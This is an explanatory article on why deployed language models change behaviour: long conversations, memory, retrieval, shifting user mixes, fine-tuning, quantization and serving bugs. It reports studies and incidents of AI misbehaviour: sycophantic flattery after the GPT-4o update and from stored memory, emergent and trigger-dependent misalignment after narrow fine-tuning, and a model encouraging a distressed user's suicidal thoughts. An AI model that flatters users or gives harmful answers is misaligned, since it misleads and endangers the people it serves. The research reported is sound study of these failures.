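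Jinnan Li and colleagues then looked for the individual answers that made the results worse. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than on the single-message version, replaced one answer at a time and replayed the rest. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure may overstate how well the method works. The researchers ran about six replays per conversation, and if each had a 15% chance of turning out better for unrelated reasons, 62% of the conversations would show at least one improvement anyway. The average over all 2,973 conversations doesn't have this problem, because the researchers didn't select those conversations for their poor results.

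*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) puts the claim as an inequality:

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

Here U stands for the user's messages and A for the model's earlier answers, so the claim is that the model would do better on average without seeing its own answers. This is plausible for tasks that the user reveals gradually, but it can't be true of conversation in general. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real chats and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer each message with different parts of the history removed. Another model judged the results. Leaving out all earlier answers lowered quality slightly in the main comparison. This makes sense, because a user's message can depend on an earlier answer, as when it says that the second reference in the model's list doesn't work. Replacing each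 answer with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping it in full.

In one example from the same study, an old answer caused a new error. A user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. When the old code was in the context, the model copied a distance setting from it and introduced a bug, but it wrote a correct program without the old code. Huang and colleagues also found that 36.4% of the later messages in the chats they studied could stand on their own, so many users could start a new conversation at that point without losing anything.

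All these experiments control exactly what stays in the context. Commercial products may automatically trim or condense a long history, as OpenAI's coding tool Codex does when it compacts a session. A bug in the code that does this is a software fault.

### Opinions and manner

A conversation can also change the views a model expresses. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to take sides on moral, safety and political questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. "Belief" here means only the position a model states. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When the other model used a specific persuasion technique, GPT-5 changed up to 72.7%.

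These percentages probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which models tend to disagree. A model may also change its position by chance when asked the same question twice. The reading experiment gives better evidence that the text caused the changes. Models read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors, and their answers to survey questions tended to move toward the author's views. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models did their own web research instead, none changed more than 11% of its positions, perhaps because the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries.

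Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing an action implied taking a side. The models' actions changed too, though sometimes less than their stated positions. After web research, however, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 1.7% of questions but its actions on 9.9%. An investigator who only asks a model for its opinion could miss such a change.

A model's manner can also shift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to track this using activations, the internal vectors a model computes for each token. They told three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for each model's normal, helpful manner. The difference is a direction, the "assistant axis", along which one can measure how far any reply departs from that manner.

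Next, other models played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long. The three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Position on the axis seems to contribute to such behaviour. When the researchers kept the activations within their normal range, the rate of harmful replies to role-play prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four capability tests.

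The measurements suggest that this kind of drift depends more on the latest message than on a gradual build-up over many turns. The content of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. So a model that has become strange in a long conversation may be responding mostly to what the user has just written. The effect of the latest message is hard to separate completely from the effect of earlier turns, because what a user writes also depends on the conversation so far.

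### Does drift keep growing?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in long conversations levels off instead of getting worse with every turn. They had three open-weight models play customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal, and compared their token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation. They measured the difference at each turn t as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Dₜ, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Dₜ stayed within a fairly narrow band, and restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 generally lowered it.

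To estimate the level at which drift settles, they fitted the line

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

to the data. If b is negative, a high value tends to come before a fall, and the expected change is zero at D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back. But b would also be negative if Dₜ simply bounced around a constant average, since an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. The data support the claim that drift did not run away, and say less about why. The conversations were also short, at around ten turns, while a coding session can last for hundreds.

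Other results are mixed. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, models' stated positions changed within the first few rounds of persuasion and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants still use the right evidence from a user's history as the state of the conversation varies. GPT-5 was nearly stable, with a retention score of 94%, against 73.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the open-weight models did worse. The claim that long chats make models worse is therefore too general to explain a particular complaint, and has to be checked for the model and task in question.

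### How memory carries effects into new conversations

Starting a new conversation removes the old text, but many products keep notes about the user and insert them into later contexts. These notes can encourage sycophancy, where a model agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026) defines a memory-dependent form of sycophancy, in which the model defers to a user's stored opinion or personal trait when the question calls for a neutral, factual answer.

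In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared three memory systems with keeping the whole conversation in the context. They wrote conversations in which users express plausible misconceptions about science, medicine or morals, and tested models from five families. Memory increased sycophancy in every condition, by up to 40%. The main cause seems to be the step that turns a conversation into notes. If a user says antibiotics cured their flu and the model explains why this is unlikely, a memory system may record the claim but not the explanation, so the next conversation starts with only the mistake.

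*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies agents that write their own notes. In its 1,600 test tasks, a user makes a claim in one chat, and a later chat tests whether the agent relies on that claim when it can't see the first chat. The study tested four remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3, and correcting the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation.

People often open a new chat to check whether the conversation is causing a problem. But a note saved in the assistant's memory can produce the same odd answer there, so they should also ask with memory switched off or from an account with no saved notes.

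### When the connected data change

Many deployed systems search for documents before they answer. The search can be written as

r = R(x, D)

where x is the search query, D the collection of documents, R the search method and r the text that ends up in the context. The model reads r, so its answer can change whenever the query, the documents or the search method changes.

The study by Handa and Azad shows how much a model's answers depend on r. They gave ten models the same questions, first without search and then with seven methods of searching the same documents, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. Averaged over five sets of questions, the models scored 23 without documents, 36 with the weakest search method and 51 with the strongest. A company that replaces its search index could therefore see answers get markedly better or worse even though the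 model and the documents are the same. A new search method counts as a change in the harness if the company runs the search itself. If it buys web search from someone else, it receives different data, perhaps with no announcement.

The query can also change while the search system stays the same. When users gave their question piece by piece, scores fell by 5.1 points if the system searched with all their messages so far, and by 7.1 points if it used only the latest one. Some of this loss occurred because the reworded questions brought up less useful passages, which led the model to answer badly.

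Handa and Azad kept the documents fixed, but a change in the documents can also change a model's answers. Suppose a shop's chatbot looks up the returns policy on the shop's website, and on Tuesday someone edits the page from 30 days to 14. The chatbot's answer changes within minutes. If the search index updates only once a week, the chatbot will keep giving the answer as 30 days until the weekend, and the change will appear on a day when nobody edited anything. A change in a tool's output can cause similar confusion. If a pricing service starts to return cents instead of euros, every total the model reports may be a hundred times too high, even though the model's arithmetic hasn't changed.

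Documents can also influence answers beyond the facts they contain. In a small follow-up test, Geng and colleagues removed the 200 sentences most relevant to each survey question from three conservative texts. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its positions, as many as with the full texts. Results were less consistent for other combinations of model and text, but an investigator can't rule out a document as the cause just because it never mentions the subject of the question.

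### When the users change

An input shift can also lower a company's overall success rate, although the model handles each request as before.

Statisticians call such a change in the mix of requests covariate shift if the correct answer to each request stays the same. In concept drift, the correct answer itself changes. (Usage varies, and some authors call both concept drift.)

Concept drift occurs, for example, when a programming library renames a function. A model that learned the old name keeps using it, so code that worked last month now fails. Users will say the model has got worse at programming, although it writes the same code as before. If the model looks up the library's current documentation, its answer changes and remains correct.

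Covariate shift is harder to notice because no single answer looks out of place. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. At first, 80% of the requests are easy, and the average success rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

Word gets round that the model is useful, people bring it harder problems, and soon only half the requests are easy:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

The average has fallen by 12 points although the model hasn't changed. It could fall even if the model improved. If success rose to 92% on easy tasks and 55% on hard ones, the average with the new mix would be only 73.5%.

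To remove the effect, an analyst calculates the success rate for each kind of task and then combines the rates using a fixed mix:

S = Σ π₀(g) × s(g), summed over the kinds of task g

where π₀(g) is the share of task type g in the old mix and s(g) is the current success rate on it. Suppose there are 1,000 requests after the shift, 500 of each kind, with 450 successes on the easy tasks and 250 on the hard ones. Easy tasks used to be 80% of requests and are now 50%, so each easy result gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Each hard result gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted number of successes is 450 × 1.6 + 250 × 0.4 = 820, which gives the original 82%.

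If the model really had become worse, some of the drop would remain after reweighting. Say its success rate on hard tasks had fallen to 40%. The raw average would be 65% and the average reweighted to the old mix would be 80%, so 2 points of the decline would be due to the model. At the new mix, the same change would lower the average by 5 points, because hard tasks are more common. Both figures are correct, so an analyst should state which mix they used.

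Reweighting is only as reliable as the categories it uses. If "hard" used to mean a long function and now means a whole program, the success rate within that category will fall, and the drop will look like a change in the model. Sorting requests by conversation length is risky because conversations also get longer when the model makes more mistakes. And if a task that was common in the old mix has almost disappeared, a few results will carry much of the weight, which makes the estimate very noisy.

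The way people write can also change. Based on the GPT-4.1 figures for coding, if the share of users who explain their task gradually rose from 20% to 50%, the average success rate would fall from about 92% to 85%. Similarly, if more people begin to use a chatbot for emotional support, Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a larger share of its replies will depart from the usual assistant style, even if its replies about code do not change.

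### The signs of each cause

Three checks help tell these causes apart. The first is to ask the same question again in a new conversation. The second is to rerun the saved transcript several times, since the answers vary by chance. The third is to run a fixed set of test prompts, each in a new conversation, and compare the answers with earlier ones.

| What has changed | New conversation | Saved transcript | Fixed prompt set |
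|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Brings back the old behaviour | Reproduces the new behaviour | Same answers as before |
| Stored memory | Brings it back only with memory off or corrected | Reproduces it if the stored notes are included | Same answers in an account without memory |
| Connected data | Does not bring it back | Reproduces it if the retrieved text is included | Changes only for prompts that use live data |
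| The mix of requests | Does not restore the average, since new requests differ too | Gives the same answers as before the shift | Same answers as before |
| The correct answers | Does not help | Gives the same answers, now wrong | Same answers, with a lower score once someone updates the answer key |

A transcript from a chat window is often too incomplete for the second check because it usually leaves out the system prompt, the stored notes and the pages that a search returned. If the company has not logged these, rerunning the visible messages may bring back the old behaviour and make a change in the data look like a passing fault.

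A fixed prompt set can also give false reassurance. Most such sets contain only single questions, and both Laban and colleagues and Jinnan Li and colleagues found that success on single messages is a poor guide to how well a model performs in a long conversation. An update that affected only long conversations could leave every answer in the set unchanged, and users would see the pattern in the first row of the table. The set should therefore also include some long conversations, saved in full from a time when the system worked well.

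## What else changes when a model is updated or fine-tuned?

Developers update a model to make specific improvements, such as better code or a friendlier tone. They usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and then replace the old weights with the new ones. The updated model often also answers differently on subjects unrelated to the update's purpose.

### Why training on one thing alters others

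A language model doesn't keep its French in one set of weights and its Python in another. Most tasks share weights, so adjusting them for one task affects others. The training software measures the model's error on some examples, called the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

θ′ = θ − η∇L_A(θ)

Here θ is the list of weights, L_A the loss on task A, η the step size and ∇L_A the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. To a first approximation, the same step changes the loss on another task B by

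ΔL_B ≈ −η(∇L_A · ∇L_B)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the products. Take a model with only two weights, gradients of (3, 1) for A and (−1, 2) for B, and a step size of 0.01. The loss on A falls by 0.1 and the loss on B rises by 0.01, because A's loss pushes the first weight down while B needs it to go up. With other gradients, B could have improved without any training of its own.

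If the new training data include no examples of B, nothing corrects this damage, and it can build up over thousands of steps. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit it by mixing old examples into the new data, taking smaller steps or training only a small set of added weights. A model can lose its safety training this way too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which small amounts of fine-tuning data, some of it harmless, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

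In reinforcement learning, software scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can change the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, because no score captures everything the developer wants. For example, if flattery raises the score, the model will flatter more.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that GPT-4 had got worse. The researchers compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, at a temperature of 0.1. One task was to think step by step and then say whether a number is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

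All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tried 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the original paper had mistaken a change in how the model answered for a loss of ability. They argued that a model gets its abilities from its long and expensive initial training, and that the cheaper fine-tuning that follows determines which of those abilities it displays.

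Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composites of their own, and the fall in accuracy became 84.0% to 51.1%. These composites were much easier than the ones their critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, had used. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs evenly from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30, which make up about 5% of the composites in that range.

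The two results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The later paper's figures imply that the June version got 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites right. If the March version still scored 97.6% on the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84.0% overall. That is close to the share of composites whose last digit shows they are not prime. So the March version may have identified these easy composites and called nearly everything else prime, which would explain why it failed on the harder set.

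The June version had also stopped showing its work. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Telling the model to think step by step had raised accuracy by 24 points in March but now made almost no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this but doubted that the March version had really done the working it showed. Both sides quote the same answer about 19,997, in which the model lists the primes up to 139 and then states, without dividing by them, that none is a factor.

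The results of a second task are harder to explain as guessing. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in an interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When the prompt asked for step-by-step working, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The working therefore helped the March version, and accuracy fell only when the prompt asked for it. This supports the critics' claim that behaviour had changed more than ability, although users who relied on that prompt did get worse answers.

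The coding results follow the same pattern. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests unedited fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which a chat window displays neatly but a Python interpreter rejects. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, the score instead rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The June version wrote better programs, but it would still have broken any product that ran its output directly.

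The researchers proposed that a decline in instruction following lay behind many of the changes, and tested this with instructions that required little other skill. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the answer, so a very small change in formatting caused the near-total failure. Other drops reflected larger changes in behaviour. When told not to apologise or call itself an AI model, GPT-4 obeyed in 74% of cases in March and 19% in June. When the researchers combined two formatting instructions, such as adding commas and capitalising letters, accuracy fell by 9.2%, although it stayed about the same for each instruction alone.

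This evidence explains part of the drift, and not all of it shows a decline. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version often failed to use the format the search program required. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

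The study provides stronger evidence that the snapshots differed. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. When the researchers ran the same snapshot twice, only 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so chance can't explain the change.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

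OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours the flattering answer, even if each signal accurately measures what it is meant to measure.

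OpenAI found no problem in its standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to exposing a model that had learned to get good ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the evaluation and trial results were positive. It has since added such a test and said that behavioural problems can now block a launch.

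The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A user who noticed an improvement on Monday morning might have been seeing the effect of the new prompt while the bad weights were still in place.

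The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which part of it was responsible, because OpenAI withdrew all the changes together. The company calls its explanation an early assessment. It had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively, although this was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year.

### Emergent misalignment

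Flattery is close to what users' ratings reward, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as suggesting violence to a user who complained about her husband.

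Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then asked it eight selected questions. A second model rated 20% of its answers as misaligned, meaning harmful in ways the developer never intended. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while GPT-4.1 gave about 50% after the same training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested, for example for a lesson on security. They therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself.

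The 20% figure overstates how often this happens across questions in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked its eight questions for their interesting answers, and that a pre-registered set of 48 gave 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 240 prompts. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a decline in all four models it tested, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights. This fits the idea that larger models are more affected, at least when they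 are trained on insecure code.

The two groups disagree about whether a developer can avoid the effect by stopping training early. In Betley and colleagues' runs on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, coding performance kept improving after misalignment began, so they doubt that early stopping would work. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before misalignment became statistically significant. The two studies used different models and different amounts of training. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on bad medical advice, however, all 12 became misaligned, and none could learn 90% of the task first.

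A model can also pass the usual tests and still be misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the eight questions again. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt to write its answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. After further training on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations, models looked safe on the standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt contained coding cues.

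In another test, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It then answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The context triggers the bad answers only because the training changed the weights, but an investigator could easily blame the conversation, since the bad answers appear only in some contexts.

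Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes them to the erosion of earlier safety training. Consistent with this, models in Schreiber and Goldstein's data that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment, although they may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. But erosion can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model, which had never had safety training.

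Another explanation is that many kinds of harmful behaviour share internal features, such as a "toxic persona", so training a model on one kind strengthens them all. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument that a broadly harmful solution is more stable than a narrow one and gives a lower loss. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes the broad solution as easier to find during training.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a single shared direction. Across 12 combinations of model and data, they measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal vectors. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the strongest correlation,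 so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activations before training can predict some of the differences between questions.

Mingxuan Li and colleagues also compared the supposed directions of misalignment in models trained on different data. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. This is fairly strong evidence that no single direction causes every case of misalignment, though several kinds of training may still share one.

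Mingxuan Li and Dubiński's results suggest that a developer should test prompts that resemble the new training data as well as a general set of questions. The general set might be enough if all such side effects had a common cause, but that is disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that misalignment scores shift with the judge and the threshold, and that they may partly reflect a general loss of ability.

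### Quantization

A provider can also change a model's answers without training it, by storing the weights less precisely, which is called quantization. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the quantized version needs fewer chips and often runs faster.

A simple method divides each weight w by a scale s, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies by s again when the model runs:

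ŵ = s × round(w/s)

Four bits allow 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a scale of 0.1 covers the group, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. If the group also contains a weight of 7, the scale has to be 1, and 0.234 becomes 0. Engineers therefore usually give each small group of weights its own scale.

The rounding errors slightly change the score of every possible next token. That rarely matters when one token scores far above the rest. But if the top two tokens score 2.00 and 1.95, a shift of 0.06 between them reverses their order. At a temperature of zero, the model then picks the other token, which can alter the rest of the answer. The loss of quality is usually small at 8 bits and tends to grow with fewer bits, but it varies with the model, the method and the task.

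Companies that host the same open-weight model may run it at different precisions under the same name. In 2023, some users suspected that OpenAI had secretly made GPT-4 worse to save computing costs, which quantization would be one way to do. OpenAI denied this. Narayanan and Kapoor said they couldn't rule it out, but that Chen, Zaharia and Zou's paper offered no evidence for it. Zaharia confirmed that he and his coauthors weren't claiming it.

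### What a change of weights looks like to users

If a provider replaces the weights everywhere at once, behaviour changes in a single step on the release date. The change appears in new conversations, even with memory switched off, and on every machine, since they all load the same weights. A defective chip, by contrast, affects only the answers it helps to compute. A change caused by new weights disappears when the provider restores the old weights and changes nothing else.

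A software release can produce the same sudden change in behaviour as new weights, in new conversations and on every machine, so restoring the old weights is the most informative of these checks. This check can't rule out that hardware faults during training damaged the new weights before release.

Staged releases blur the step. If a share f of requests goes to the new snapshot, the average failure rate is

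(1 − f) × p_old + f × p_new

Suppose the old snapshot fails on 5% of requests and the new one on 15%. As the provider raises the new snapshot's share of requests from 10% to 50% and then to 100%, the average failure rate rises from 6% to 10% to 15%. The model seems to be getting gradually worse, although neither snapshot changes. If the router assigns whole accounts to a version, one person sees a sudden change while a colleague sees none. If it assigns each request separately, the same person gets both versions and may suspect an intermittent fault. Trials before the launch make the change even harder to date. Some users of GPT-4o, for example, had the flattering version before its official release.

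Aliases also hide the date, so users have to work it out from release notes, if there are any. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but thought the lack of release notes was possibly the biggest issue, because developers were building on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

An outside investigator may not be able to restore the old snapshot either. In 2023, OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Saved answers from the old version can still help show statistically that behaviour has changed, but once the snapshot is gone, nobody outside the company can check whether the old weights would restore the old behaviour.

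## How do changes in the surrounding software alter behaviour while the weights stay the same?

Users complained about Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic traced their problems to three bugs in its serving software, the code that runs the weights, so restoring old weights would not have helped. When users of Claude Code complained again in March and April 2026, the causes were in the harness.

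### Three bugs in August 2025

The first bug began on August 5, when Anthropic's router misdirected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work over servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to these long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers. One possibility is that some methods of extending a model's context window slightly reduce quality on short texts.

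About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A rare bug can reach that many people because each of them sends many requests. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 50 has a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted. Anthropic's router tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so the bug probably reached fewer people than this calculation suggests but affected them more.

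The second bug was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on August 25. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2.

The third bug arrived on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates) with new code for selecting tokens.

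### How the most probable token disappeared

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the software should always pick that token. Its engineers added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Anthropic's models compute next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits, so by default the compiler may convert some operations to fp32 to save time. One operation could therefore use a rounded probability while another used a more exact one.

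Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4012. Near that value, bf16 can store only multiples of 1/512, so it rounds 0.4012 to 0.4004. If one operation sets the cutoff for the top token at 0.4012 and another compares the rounded value with it, the top token falls below the cutoff and is dropped. Anthropic's code is more complicated, but operations at different precisions also gave different results for which token was the most probable.

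In August 2025, engineers rewrote the token-selection code to remove the mismatch. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing the workaround exposed a defect in a different operation, approximate top-k.

A top-k operation finds the k most probable tokens. An exact version is slow when the probabilities are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used an approximate one that may make mistakes among the least likely candidates, where they shouldn't matter much. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be missing. If four candidates have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% and the first is missing, the software has to choose among the other three, and the second candidate's chance rises from 25% to 62.5%. A single wrong choice can put a bug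 in a program or change how a sentence continues.

The December workaround had accidentally been hiding this defect. Because the defect depended on batch size, a user who repeated a failed request might get a good answer.

Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code on September 4. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. Engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k and ran some further operations in fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency. The fix may have changed some answers slightly, because exact top-k can include different tokens near the top-p threshold.

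Although the third bug appeared only on TPUs, it was a software fault, because the TPUs correctly carried out wrong instructions that the compiler had produced. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, but that alone doesn't rule out a hardware fault, since a defective TPU's results would also differ from theirs. Any healthy TPU given the same instructions and the same batch should produce the same error, whereas a physical defect affects only a particular device. Anthropic could therefore send the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduced the error, and could stop the failures by rolling back code instead of replacing chips.

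### Why three bugs looked like random decline

The bugs overlapped, but they affected different models and platforms.

| Bug | Models | Platforms | Dates on Anthropic's own API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own; far fewer requests on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI | August 5 to September 4, when Anthropic began releasing the fix |
| Wrong characters | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own only | August 25 to 28 for Opus, to September 2 for Sonnet |
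| Missing top token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own only | From August 25 or 26 to September 4 for Haiku, to September 12 for Opus 3 |

At the end of August, a Sonnet 4 user on Anthropic's platform could have encountered two of these bugs and perhaps all three. Someone using the same model through Amazon could have encountered only the misrouting, which never affected more than 0.18% of requests there. An Opus 4.1 user might have had problems for only four days. If these users had compared their experiences online, they would have disagreed about when the problems began, what they looked like and whether they were over.

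Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because most requests were unaffected. If misrouting lowered the success rate on affected requests by a hypothetical 20 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by only 0.16 points when the bug affected 0.8% of requests, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour, when it affected 16%. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its engineers also make spot checks and try new software on a small group of users first, but both can easily miss a bug that appears only with certain routes or batch sizes.

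User reports might have filled the gap, but when they increased sharply on August 29, staff didn't connect them with a load-balancing change that seemed routine. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users hadn't submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug.

Anthropic explained the problem publicly in stages. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted on its status page on September 9, described two bugs as resolved. Three days later, the company added that the second bug had also affected Opus 3. It published the full postmortem, which covered three bugs, on September 17, six weeks after the misrouting began.

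### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the serving software was working normally, but Anthropic had made three changes to Claude Code that also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Claude Code sends this setting to the API with each request, and a lower setting generally makes the model write less reasoning before it answers or acts. The same weights therefore generate the final answer from different preceding text. In Anthropic's tests before release, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the loss of quality acceptable. It reversed the decision on April 7. By April 23, when it published its postmortem, the default was above high for the newly released Opus 4.7 and high for all other models.

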